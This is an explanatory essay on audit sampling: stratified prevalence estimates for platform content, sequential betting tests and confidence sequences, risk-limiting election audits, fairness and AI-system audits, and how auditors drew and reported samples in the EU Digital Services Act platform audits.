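YouTube forms its strata with a classifier, a program that scores each video by how likely it is to break the rules. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google commissioned and paid for, illustrates the method with invented figures for a day on which reviewers check 4,000 views:

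| Risk score of the video | Share of all views | Rate of violations | Views sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

On average, the sample would contain about 24 violations, or 0.61% of the 4,000 views. That is three times the true rate, because the sample deliberately overrepresents risky videos. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all views corrects this and gives 0.20%. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views to be equally precise. Because people judge the sampled views, poor classifier scores would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it.

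YouTube adjusts the sample sizes every day, using the rates in each group over the previous 90 days. Barnett found the sampling method statistically sound, but did not have access to the underlying data or evaluate the quality of the human reviews.

### Who sees the bad views

YouTube's strata sort videos rather than viewers. They make the overall average more precise, but that average can be low even when a small group of viewers sees many violations. Suppose minors account for 2% of a platform's views, and 2% of their views are of content that breaks a rule, compared with 0.06% for everyone else. The platform would report an overall rate of about 0.10%, a twentieth of the rate for minors. A random sample of 4,000 views would include only about 80 by minors, with one or two violations among them, which is far too few to detect the problem.

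The remedy is to sample minors as a separate stratum and publish their violation rate separately. EU audit rules require samples to take account of vulnerable groups. If 299 sampled views by minors contained no violations, that would show with 95% confidence that their rate is below 1%. A sample of all views would need to include about 15,000 to capture that many by minors.

This only works if the platform knows who the minors are. Chapman and Steinberg report, citing court filings, that Snapchat's sign-up form in the United States has suggested an age of 18 since 2017. A child who leaves that age unchanged would fall in the adult stratum.

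Minors are also not always a small group. In the same filings, users aged 13 to 17 reportedly account for nearly half of all time spent on Snapchat, while Snap's chief executive put teenagers at about a fifth of daily users. An average weighted by time would therefore give minors much more influence than one that counts each user once.

Even a separate rate for minors is an average, so it doesn't show how views are distributed among them. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* notes that a person who sees the same post every morning for a week accounts for seven views but only one viewer. A thousand views of self-harm videos might come from a thousand teenagers who saw one each, or from ten who saw a hundred each. The second case is probably much more dangerous, but the prevalence is the same. Chapman and Steinberg recommend publishing how use is distributed across users, not just averages.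 TikTok has measured this distribution internally for time spent, and described use at the 99th percentile, the level that only the top 1% of users exceed, as objectively harmful. An auditor could similarly measure how many violations the most exposed 1% of minors see in a week.

### Should worse violations count for more?

In monetary unit sampling, an invoice that is 40% wrong counts as 40% of an error. Prevalence metrics count every violating view equally, so a view of a banned gambling video adds as much to YouTube's rate as a view of a video encouraging suicide. Meta explicitly assumes in its definition that harm is proportional to views. That seems clearly false across different kinds of violation, which is a good reason to give each kind its own weight.

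The objection is that severity has no agreed unit. Platforms rank violations by severity, but a weighted average also requires knowing how many times worse one violation is than another. When a video breaks several rules, for example, YouTube's reviewers record the most severe violation as the reason for removal, and Facebook has compared its queue to triage in an emergency room. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) notes that EU audit rules refer to the "probability and severity of risks", but that phrase doesn't define a unit. Snap publishes a separate rate for "Severe Harms", which was 0.0003% in late 2025, but its rate for child sexual exploitation and abuse alone was 0.00105%, so the "severe" class apparently leaves out part of that category.

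The choice of weights can reverse a conclusion. For example, a platform might have had nine mild violations and one severe one per 10,000 views last year, and five mild and three severe this year. Prevalence has fallen from 0.10% to 0.08%, but if a severe violation counts as ten mild ones, the weighted total has risen from 19 to 35. The two years' totals are equal if a severe violation counts as two mild ones.

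That calculation also suggests an answer to the objection. An auditor can conclude that this platform got worse without knowing the exact weight, as long as encouraging suicide should count more than twice as much as a gambling violation, and most people would agree that it should. Auditors can publish the rate for each kind of violation and state which weights would change the verdict. A single index would hide reasonable disagreements about those weights.

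Large weights also magnify sampling error. If a sample of 4,000 views contains no violations of the worst kind, the upper limit on their rate is about 0.075%. With a weight of 100, that is equivalent to a 7.5% rate of mild violations, so the upper limit on the whole index would depend mostly on a kind of violation that did not appear in the sample. To lower that limit, the auditor would have to sample many more of the views where the worst violations are likely.

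## Extending a sample or stopping it early

An auditor who finds one deviation in 59 invoices has narrowly missed passing and will be tempted to check a few more. The upper limits described so far do not account for these extra checks, because they are calculated as if the auditor had chosen the sample size beforehand and would have stopped there whatever the result.

### What repeated looks do to the risk

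Suppose the auditor checks 59 invoices and passes the company if none is a deviation. Otherwise, the auditor extends the sample to 93 invoices and allows one deviation, then to 124 and allows two, 153 and three, and finally 181 and four. If the company's true deviation rate is 5%, it has at most a 5% chance of passing any one of these plans used alone. When the auditor uses them in sequence, the company has five chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises to about 12%.

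Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* tabulates how often a trial of two equally good treatments will show a "significant" difference at least once if researchers test at the 5% level at every look. The false alarm rate is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, and 19% with ten. These figures assume equally spaced looks and bell-curve data, so they don't carry over exactly to invoices. With unlimited looks the rate reaches 100%, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*. A false alarm in a trial corresponds to incorrect acceptance in the invoice audit, because the auditor is looking for evidence that the error rate is below 5%.

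Some extensions do little harm, including the doubling rule that two of the large accounting firms use. Suppose a team that finds one deviation in 59 invoices may still pass the control if the next 59 are clean. At a 5% deviation rate, this option raises the risk of incorrect acceptance from 4.8% to 5.6%. Unplanned extensions are worse, because nobody can calculate the risk of a rule that the auditor makes up during the audit.

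### Betting against a high deviation rate

One repair is to schedule every look in advance and make each test stricter. A more flexible one replaces the test with a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the deviation rate is at least 5%. The payouts would be fair if the rate were exactly 5%. With a moderate bet, each clean item multiplies the stake by 1.025 and each deviation multiplies it by 0.525. At a 5% rate the average multiplier is

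0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1

so the auditor gains nothing on average. At a higher rate the auditor loses on average.

When the stake reaches $20, the auditor rejects the claim and the company passes. This rule relies on a theorem called Ville's inequality. If a stake starts at $1, can't go below zero and gains nothing on average, the chance that it *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise a gambler could come out ahead, on average, in a fair game by stopping at $20. The theorem holds no matter when the auditor stops, so the auditor can check the stake after each invoice, stop when the audit budget runs out, or return later to sample more, and the risk of incorrect acceptance stays at or below 5%.

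Each item multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(0.05 − x), where x is 1 for a deviation and 0 for a clean item, and λ sets the size of the bet. The moderate bet has λ = 0.5. The largest λ that keeps the stake from going negative is 1/0.95.

| Bet | Each clean item | Each deviation | Items needed if all are clean | Extra clean items per deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | × 1.025 | × 0.525 | 122 | about 26 |
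| Bolder | × 1.042 | × 0.2 | 73 | about 39 |
| Boldest | × 1.053 | × 0 | 59 | none suffice |

The boldest bet reproduces the ordinary sample of 59. One deviation wipes out the stake, and no amount of later evidence can restore it.

The "bolder" bet is the best choice if the true rate is 1%. A company with that rate would pass after about 120 invoices on average, whereas the fixed plan described earlier takes 181 and still fails 4% of such companies. But being able to stop at any time can also mean checking more invoices. A fixed plan that allows one deviation needs 93, while a company with one deviation needs 113 under the bolder bet and 149 under the moderate one. The auditor can also change the bet from item to item based on earlier results, as long as each bet is set before drawing the next invoice.

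No bet works quickly for a company whose true rate is just under the limit. If that rate is 4%, even the best bet needs roughly 2,700 invoices on average, and with the moderate bet the stake will usually shrink.

### A limit that holds at every look

The same game can produce an upper limit that the auditor can read at any time. The auditor plays a separate game against each possible deviation rate and rules out a rate when the stake against it reaches 20. The upper limit is the highest rate not ruled out. A series of limits or intervals like this is called a confidence sequence, and with 95% probability *all* of them are right. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability of being right only for a single sample size chosen in advance.

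After 59 clean invoices, the moderate bet gives an upper limit of 10.4%, compared with the ordinary limit of 4.95%. After 200, it gives 3.0%, compared with 1.5%. With this bet, the auditor can check the results as often as they like, but the upper limit is about twice as high.

### Why elections suit this method

Election officials have used sequential tests for years in risk-limiting audits. They draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence confirms the reported winner or they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the highest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result.

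*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) bases such audits on confidence sequences. In a race between Alice and Bob, a vote for Alice counts as 1, a vote for Bob as 0 and an invalid ballot as ½. Alice won if the average is above ½, so the auditor bets that it is. If officials report 2,750 votes for Alice and 2,250 for Bob, the paper's formula multiplies the stake by 1.1 for each Alice ballot and by 0.9 for each Bob ballot. If the reported totals are wrong, the bet may be poor and the audit may take longer, but the risk limit still holds.

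Waudby-Smith and colleagues simulated an audit of the 2019 Canadian federal election in Waterloo, Ontario, where the Liberal candidate received 31,085 of 63,708 votes. About 160 ballots were enough to confirm the win over every rival. Closer races require more ballots. For a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, cite about 1,200 ballots if auditors can compare each one with the machine's record of it. If they can only compare totals for whole batches, an audit in Connecticut would take more than 500,000. *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the state's audit of 20 contests in November 2026 involved a hand count of over a million ballots.

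These audits are unusually strong because the paper ballots exist independently of the software that counted them, and a full hand count is always available. If the sample never becomes convincing, officials count every ballot and correct the result if necessary. An unlucky sample therefore means more work for them, but it can't overturn a correct result.

Even here the sampling frame has to be right. Auditors need a manifest, which lists how many ballots each batch contains, and Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in it about as large as the winning margin can void the guarantee. They estimate that compiling it by hand takes 95% to 99% of total audit time in large states at moderate margins. They propose weighing or measuring the stacks to get rough counts, then using a sample of batches to check the machines' more precise counts.

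A platform audit has a weaker version of both safeguards. Logs can list the feeds that users saw, but the company's software writes the logs, and there is no paper copy to check them against. Reviewers could perhaps examine every item in a small category, but not a year of views. An audit of a frontier model has neither safeguard, since nobody can list all the possible inputs, let alone test them. An audit of company accounts falls somewhere in between, because the auditor can check every recorded transaction if necessary, but the company keeps the records.

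Without a full count, an audit can run out of money before it reaches an answer, so somebody has to decide beforehand how to treat an inconclusive result. Counting it as a failure preserves the 5% limit on incorrect acceptance but can fail companies that deserved to pass, while if it counts as a pass, the limit no longer holds.

### From ballots to dollars

Transactions don't all count equally, as ballots do, so the risk-limiting financial audit that Shekhar and colleagues propose draws them in proportion to their recorded value, as in monetary unit sampling, and adjusts the bets to match. The auditor chooses a width ε and an error probability δ, and samples until the confidence sequence is no wider than ε. The final interval contains the true misstated share of the money with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.05 and the ledger totals $10 million, the auditor ends with a range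 for the misstated amount that is at most $500,000 wide, at 95% confidence.

The method can also use predictions, for example from an AI system that reads receipts and estimates how wrong each entry is. If the auditor knows that the predictions are accurate to within, say, 10%, the best approach is to sample in proportion to recorded value times predicted error. Usually nobody knows this for a new client, so the auditor keeps sampling by value and adjusts each result according to whether the item's predicted error was above or below average. The size of the adjustment depends on how well predictions have matched the auditor's findings so far, so useless predictions soon have little influence. The guarantee holds either way, which makes this a sensible way to use an unproven AI system in an audit. The system's mistakes create extra work for the auditor but don't make the conclusion less reliable.

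Shekhar and colleagues tested this mostly on simulated ledgers, with ε and δ at 0.05. When every transaction was equally likely to be drawn, the auditor had to check the entire ledger, unless they also used the fact that unchecked items can't be more than 100% wrong. Sampling by value let the auditor stop much sooner, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. Another test used house prices as a ledger of 250 entries, with invented errors. Predictions of those errors saved more work when their correlation with the true errors was 0.82 than when it was 0.71. The paper gives no overall percentage for the savings, and real ledgers may behave differently. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers funded the research.

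### Sequential audits of algorithms

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to models that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. The auditor bets that the model's average output differs between two groups and declares the model unfair when the stake reaches 20. The paper uses credit, census and insurance records to compare betting with an ordinary test run on each new batch of data. The ordinary test had a false alarm rate far above the intended level unless it was corrected for repeated testing, and the corrected version was usually slower than betting. Betting also kept false alarms within the limit in an experiment that replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps.

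This audit reverses the burden of proof in the invoice audit. It presumes the model is fair until the evidence shows otherwise, so stopping without a finding does not show that the model is fair.

Sequential tests save the most queries when the true gap is far from the tolerated limit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) audited models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and tolerated a gap of 5 percentage points between men and women. When the gap in predictions was 17 points, the test detected the violation after an average of 191 queries, out of a maximum of 4,000. The paper also compared how often the models correctly identified men and women who earned that much. Those gaps were about 8 points, and 70% to 80% of the audits ended without an answer. A fixed sample got every case right, but it included all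 3,362 people in the pool. Unlike betting tests, the sequential method has stopping thresholds that carry no exact guarantee, and in 2 of 20 runs it reported a violation for a model whose gap was under 1 point.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) uses sequential testing to check whether providers bill customers for the right number of tokens. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how soon betting tests can stop.

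Testers of AI systems often choose each new case in light of the last result, concentrating on whatever seems to be going wrong. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, show that betting also works for this kind of testing. The auditor bets that the system performs below a required standard on some sizeable group of inputs, and may change the suspected group at every step. In one experiment, they audited a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In simulations, an auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

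Passing a system is much harder. Because the auditor looks for difficult cases, the results can't measure the system's average performance. A pass shows only that this auditor's search did not keep finding failures, and in the simulations, systems with a serious flaw often passed when the search strategy was weak. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid test of this kind can usefully pass a system before the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance, although an auditor who finds a failure can stop early.

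## How European platform audits draw and report their samples

The auditors who check very large platforms under the DSA mostly draw a small sample of fixed size and count the deviations, which is simpler than betting. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules for these audits. Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024 and the second a year later, and the third began to appear in late November 2026. Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor.

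### What the auditor has to show

Most of the regulation's vocabulary comes from accounting, including reasonable assurance, the materiality threshold and the three components of audit risk. The auditor may express the threshold in numbers or words.

In European platform audits, audit risk is the chance of any incorrect conclusion, including wrongly failing a platform, whereas in financial auditing it is the chance of missing a material error. Inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks a rule, but control and detection risk concern a "misstatement", which means an omission or error in what the platform tells the auditor or in the test environment it provides. If a platform accurately reports that a tenth of its replies to complaints are late, it may have broken a rule without misstating anything. Because the three risks don't describe successive stages of one failure, multiplying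 them, as in the audit risk model, wouldn't give the chance of a wrong conclusion.

For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". In the invoice audit, a company failed whenever the auditor could not show from the sample that its deviation rate was low enough. Under the regulation, the auditor also needs reasonable assurance that a platform did not comply before giving a negative conclusion. An auditor with too little evidence for a positive or negative conclusion must give no conclusion and explain why.

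### Criteria that come from the platform

Before the audit starts, the platform must hand over a description of its internal controls, any risk analysis it has made, and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor then bases the audit criteria on those benchmarks.

Many of the DSA's terms are too vague to test until somebody defines them. For example, platforms must let users change their recommender options in a way that is "directly and easily accessible". *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared how platforms defined that phrase in the first round of audits. Facebook's definition was "intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points". Snap's only required that the tools be available to all users. Pinterest's required a pop-up at first and access with one click afterwards. TikTok redacted its definition. A setting four menus deep could pass under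 Snap's definition but would fail under Pinterest's.

An auditor can say that a benchmark is too lax, but if the platform meets it, the European Commission expects the conclusion to be "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance. This is somewhat like a financial audit in which the company chooses the tolerable error rate for its own invoices and the auditor can only comment on that choice.

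### When the auditor must test the algorithm

For every obligation, the auditor must test the platform's internal controls and carry out "substantive analytical procedures", which means analysing information such as logs and documents to judge whether the platform complies. Direct tests of compliance, such as experiments on the recommender, are compulsory only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or decides that they are necessary.

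According to the regulation's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding by themselves, audits of algorithmic systems should include tests. These could use simulated environments, automated collection of data from the live service and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. The binding articles require less, so an auditor can apparently audit a recommender without looking at any feeds, as long as nothing in the paperwork looks suspicious. Suspicious paperwork seems like the wrong trigger for testing, because a platform's documents are unlikely to raise doubts about a fault the platform hasn't noticed.

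### A sampling rule without a number

The article on sampling asks for a lot. The auditor must choose the sample's size and method so as to minimise detection risk, without interference from the platform. The sample has to be representative and, "as appropriate", take account of:

- the whole audit period
- changes to the service and its context during that period
- personalisation and other features of the algorithms
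- other relevant divisions of the data
- particular groups, such as minors and minorities

The audit report must justify the sample size and the sampling method. A recital adds that the auditor should, for example, sample from the different groups of users that personalisation creates, or else state the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable.

Neither the article nor the recital gives a confidence level, a tolerable rate or a minimum sample size. Auditors can't derive these figures from the reference to "minimising" detection risk, because that risk is lowest when they check everything.

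To illustrate how many feeds the rule could require, suppose an auditor wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of feeds deviate from a requirement. The auditor wants this separately for minors and adults, with profiling on and off, in each half of the year, which makes eight groups. If no deviations are allowed, each group needs 59 feeds, or 472 in total. If the auditor spread 25 feeds over the eight groups, each would get about three. Finding no deviations in three feeds would show, at the same confidence, only that the group's deviation rate is below about 63%.

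An auditor could fairly read the rule as requiring a representative sample but not a separate conclusion for each group. The result would then be an average, which can hide a high rate among minors.

Leaving the number out is also defensible. Solarova and colleagues criticise auditors' wide discretion, but they also warn that rigid standards might not suit such different platforms. Some obligations need no sampling, since an auditor can simply read the terms and conditions. However, the Commission could let auditors choose their own confidence level and tolerable rate while requiring them to publish both for every sample. This would take almost no extra work, and readers could then work out what a clean result meant.

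### Twenty-five items

Three large accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. EY's reports disclosed the most about sampling in a comparison by Sekwenz and colleagues. EY used attribute sampling and gave the example of a sample of 25 for a population of more than 250 occurrences. For smaller populations, it sampled 10%, with a minimum of 5.

The table shows the upper limit for each of these samples, at 95% confidence, if it contains no deviations.

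| Items in the population | Items EY samples | Deviations still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 21 (42%) |
| 100 | 10 | 24 (24%) |
| 250 | 25 | 26 (10.4%) |
| Many thousands | 25 | 11.3% |

Sampling 10% of a small population makes the test weak because, as with the invoices, a small population doesn't allow a much smaller sample. To rule out six deviations among 50 items, an auditor would need to check 19 of them, but a 10% sample would include only 5.

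Small populations can also be important. A platform might make 50 major changes to its ranking system in a year, each of which could affect every user's feed, and its rules might require a safety review before each change. If the platform skipped the review for 21 of them, an auditor who checked five changes at random would still have a 5.6% chance of finding no skipped reviews.

According to Sekwenz and colleagues, EY states in its reports that other sampling approaches don't apply because the populations have no quantitative dimension, such as the monetary balances in a financial audit. That isn't quite right for a platform, where auditors can use views instead of dollars. They could give a change that reached 100 million people a better chance of selection than one that reached ten thousand.

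#### After an exception

If a sample of 25 contained an exception, EY's word for a deviation, EY tested at least 15 more items, for a total of at least 40. Each sample size is reasonable on its own, since a clean sample of 25 and a sample of 40 with one deviation both give an upper limit of 11.3%. But using them one after the other is a problem because it gives the platform two chances to pass.

Sekwenz and colleagues don't report how EY decided after the extra items. If one exception followed by 15 clean items counted as a pass, the chances would be as follows:

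| True deviation rate | Chance of 25 clean items | Chance of passing with the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 95% |
| 5% | 28% | 45% |
| 10% | 7% | 11% |
| 11.3% | 5.0% | 7.6% |

The risk of incorrect acceptance at 11.3% therefore rises from 5% to about 7.6%. This is reasonable if the auditor discloses it, because far fewer good services fail. The second row shows a more serious problem, which is that a service where one item in twenty fails would pass nearly half the time.

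Whether that matters depends on the tolerable rate, which the reports seldom make clear. EY's audit of Snapchat is an exception. Sekwenz and colleagues report that it gave a materiality threshold of 95% and an actual or projected error of 5%, which presumably means that up to 5% of the items could fail. A sample of 25 with no deviations gives only 72% confidence that the deviation rate is below 5%.

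A negative conclusion would also be hard to support. At 95% confidence, an auditor would need at least four exceptions in 25 items to show that the rate is above 5%. With zero to three exceptions, the sample alone therefore supports neither a positive nor a negative conclusion at a 5% threshold. Read literally, the regulation would require the auditor to withhold a conclusion or collect more evidence.

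#### The other firms

KPMG and Deloitte disclosed less. KPMG mostly selected items at random, and selected more where it judged the risk to be higher. Deloitte used both statistical and non-statistical samples. It said that mathematical models determined its sample sizes, but didn't name the models or explain when it relied on judgement instead. One of its few concrete figures is from the Zalando audit, where it checked whether 16 notices had been answered within 30 days. Even if all 16 replies had been on time, up to 17% of all replies could have been late.

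Sekwenz and colleagues want more standardisation, and these descriptions support their case. The regulation requires auditors to justify their sample size, and stating only that they used a model hardly does that. Even EY's disclosure falls short, because it gives a general rule but does not identify which attributes the samples tested or which obligations they belonged to.

### Five ways to check the same option

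None of these numbers is a count of the feeds an auditor looked at. Two of the DSA's rules deal directly with recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of the recommender and, where they offer several options, to let users choose between them. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Chapman's comparison of the first-round audits shows that auditors checked these options in different ways.

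| Platform and auditor | What the auditor did | What this could show |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Whether the options have some effect |
| Facebook (EY) | Inspected the interface, Meta's description of the system and sample changes | Whether the options exist and users can find them |
| Pinterest (EY) | Examined the documentation and code of the models | Whether the design responds to an opt-out from profiling |
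| Snapchat (EY) | Sampled recommender systems from an inventory and checked that Snap had tested and approved them under its own policies | Whether staff followed the procedure |
| X (FTI Consulting) | Could not carry out the planned substantive tests, for lack of audit resources | Little about how the options work |

The same firm conducted the first four audits, so their differences can't simply reflect different auditors' house styles. The Snapchat audit sampled whole recommender systems, so its result describes approvals rather than feeds, regardless of sample size.

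Chapman considers the YouTube test the most robust and recommends it for other audits. It is the only test in the table that clearly examined what the recommender produced. But Solarova and colleagues point out that the auditors reported no measure of how much the options changed the recommendations. A recommender's output varies from one visit to the next, so a difference before and after changing an option doesn't prove that the option caused it. The auditor would also need to know how much two feeds differ when the options stay the same.

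Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok got a negative conclusion when KPMG admitted to gaps in its evidence on the platform's recommender. Other platforms got positive conclusions, although their auditors faced similar difficulties and published little evidence of having solved them. If admitting to gaps led to the negative conclusion, auditors who are candid put their clients at a disadvantage. The negative conclusion also seems inconsistent with the regulation, under which missing evidence should lead to no conclusion instead of a negative one.

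### Why a small sample might be enough

The best defence of these audits is that a sample of 25 is meant to test a control, not to estimate the share of bad feeds. Many of a platform's controls act the same way every time. Suppose software sends a confirmation whenever a user reports illegal content. If the code works for one ordinary report, it will almost certainly work for the next million, so 25 confirmations are more than enough. The auditor still needs to check whether anyone changed the code during the year.

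When people operate a control, such as the review of complaints, failures will vary from case to case. Even then, a sample of 25 items with no failures gives 93% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. This is in line with how large accounting firms test a company's controls. Like those firms, the platform auditor also has other evidence, including interviews, documents and observation.

This seems right for confirmations, deadlines and published terms. For personalised ranking it fails, because the same code can treat two users differently.

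The switch that turns off profiling works the same way for everyone, but a feed passes through several stages, and one of them might keep using a viewer's watch history after the viewer has opted out. A new account has no history to use, so a test of 25 new accounts would miss the fault, as would a test of 2,500. The fault would appear only in the feeds of people who had used the platform for a while.

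An auditor who sampled real users at random could find such a fault, but a sample of 25 would be too small. If the fault affected 3% of users, the sample would miss it 47% of the time. The DSA's strictest rules begin to apply to platforms with 45 million users in the EU, and 3% of that number is 1.35 million people.

A control can also run reliably and still produce the wrong result. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations of why a user sees a video. For accounts that had never commented on anything, 34% of the videos came with the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor checking only that explanations exist would have recorded no deviations.

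Sampling over a short period causes a similar problem. If a platform releases a new ranking model every week, 25 feeds from a single week are evidence about only one of the year's 52 versions.

Auditors seem to have accepted part of this. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that in the second round, no platform's controls over its recommender were mature enough for auditors to rely on alone, so they always added substantive work or used it instead. That weakens the defence for recommenders, but how much the substantive work adds depends on what it consisted of, and many reports don't describe their testing approach consistently.

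### One negative conclusion is enough

In the first round of audits, 16 of the 19 overall opinions were negative, and in the second, 19 of 23 were. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating them on so many points.

The conclusions on individual obligations look much better:

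| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Both sets of figures can be true because, under the regulation, a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. X's second audit, for example, covered 75 requirements. If each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, a platform would receive no negative conclusions only about 1% of the time. In reality, negative conclusions cluster on certain platforms, so a few others receive none.

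The same arithmetic applies to the auditor's mistakes. If an auditor had a 1% chance of wrongly failing each obligation, a platform that met all 75 would still get a negative opinion 53% of the time.

The strict rule makes the overall opinion nearly useless for comparing platforms, and a reader learns much more from the individual conclusions. There is still a case for the rule, since each obligation is a legal duty and a company that meets 74 out of 75 has not fully complied with the law.

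The share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, which KPMG, itself an auditor of several of these platforms, describes as a steady improvement. Some of the fall probably does reflect improvement, but the percentages exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion. An obligation that moves from "negative" to "unable to conclude" therefore lowers the negative share even if nothing on the platform has changed.

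Results can also change sharply between rounds for reasons that readers can't see. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of any platform in the second, with the same auditor. Its compliance may have worsened, or the auditor may have looked more closely. Publishing the sample size and criteria for each test would help readers tell these explanations apart.

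In the second round, the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about their reports and how they can contest it had the highest share of negative conclusions, at 43%. For the recommender rules, the share fell from between 13% and 25% to zero. Platforms may have fixed their disclosures, which are most of what those rules require. Or auditors may find failures mainly where they can count them. They can tell from its date that a notice was late, but a switch that only partly works looks much like one that works.

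### X changes its auditor

Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public debate or fundamental rights. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X told FTI that it had assessed its data-related risks separately, but didn't provide that assessment.

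FTI reached these conclusions while the Commission was investigating X over the same duties. The other big firms avoid doing this. Their industry group, the European Contact Group, advises auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability, since a later decision could contradict them.

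X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law requires. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the second audit. Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit regimes require it periodically to protect independence. X may have had ordinary commercial reasons for the change, but it was convenient for X because BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its public archive of advertisements, one of the subjects on which BDO had given no conclusion.

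The Contact Group's reasoning has some merit, since an auditor should hesitate when relevant evidence may be missing. But auditors always lack some evidence, and the regulation requires only reasonable assurance. FTI showed that an auditor could still reach a conclusion. If auditors decline to give conclusions whenever an investigation opens, and investigations take years, the audits will provide the least information about the platforms that most concern the regulator.

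#### Reading the sampling appendix

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, which covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, has a one-page appendix entitled "Test Procedures and Sampling Methodology". The page describes control tests and substantive tests, and defines inquiry, observation and inspection. Although it is presented as an outline of the sampling methods, it gives no sample size, selection method, tolerable rate or confidence level. It refers readers to another appendix for the details of the tests.

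The recommender entries in that other appendix describe asking staff, reading the terms and documentation, and looking at the interface. To check that users could choose between recommender options, BDO confirmed that the home page has tabs called "For You" and "Following" and that users can reach them easily. It did not report comparing what the two tabs show. Some published entries have a gap where the description of the selected items would be, so the confidential version may contain more detail.

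For the recommender rules and several others, BDO states that it applied no materiality "given the nature of this obligation". That is fine for a rule about what the terms and conditions must contain, because the auditor can read the whole document. But BDO uses the same wording for the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. There it could mean that not even one such advertisement is tolerable, in which case no sample could establish compliance, or that BDO set no threshold, in which case readers can't tell how many failures would have changed the conclusion.

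The risk ratings are also odd. Under the audit risk model, auditors should set a low detection risk where inherent risk is high. BDO rates detection risk as "medium" for every obligation with a high inherent risk, and as "low" only where inherent risk is low or medium. The ratings may describe how hard a failure would be to spot rather than how much risk BDO was willing to accept, but they don't explain the sample sizes under either reading.

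Of the 75 requirements, 51 got a positive conclusion, with or without comments, and 10 were under investigation. X reported that nothing had triggered the other 14 during the period, so BDO assessed only the design of the procedures for them. X's report is easy to believe for some of the 14, such as the one concerning the Commission's emergency powers in a crisis, which the Commission had not used.

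Others are more surprising, including the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X may well suspend such users under its own rules and not count them under the DSA. An auditor can't sample from an empty list, so it would have been more useful to ask whether the list should have been empty. The report also records no changes to the audited systems in ten months, which is hard to reconcile with a constantly retrained recommender. If BDO accepted this, it had no reason to spread its samples across versions of the system, as the sampling rule would otherwise suggest.

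BDO gave a negative overall opinion, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any obligation. It said the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the 10 requirements it could not assess. The regulation reserves a negative opinion for audits with at least one negative conclusion, and has a separate provision for auditors who can't reach an opinion. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors, in much the same position, gave no overall opinion. So a negative opinion can mean either that the auditor found a breach or that it could not assess some requirements.

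### The third round

The third round has a wider scope. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, by authors from KPMG, lists the additions, which include a code of conduct on disinformation for the platforms that signed it and new rules on giving researchers access to data. Auditors could also use the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors as a benchmark. Under these non-binding guidelines, for example, asking users their age is no longer sufficient by itself.

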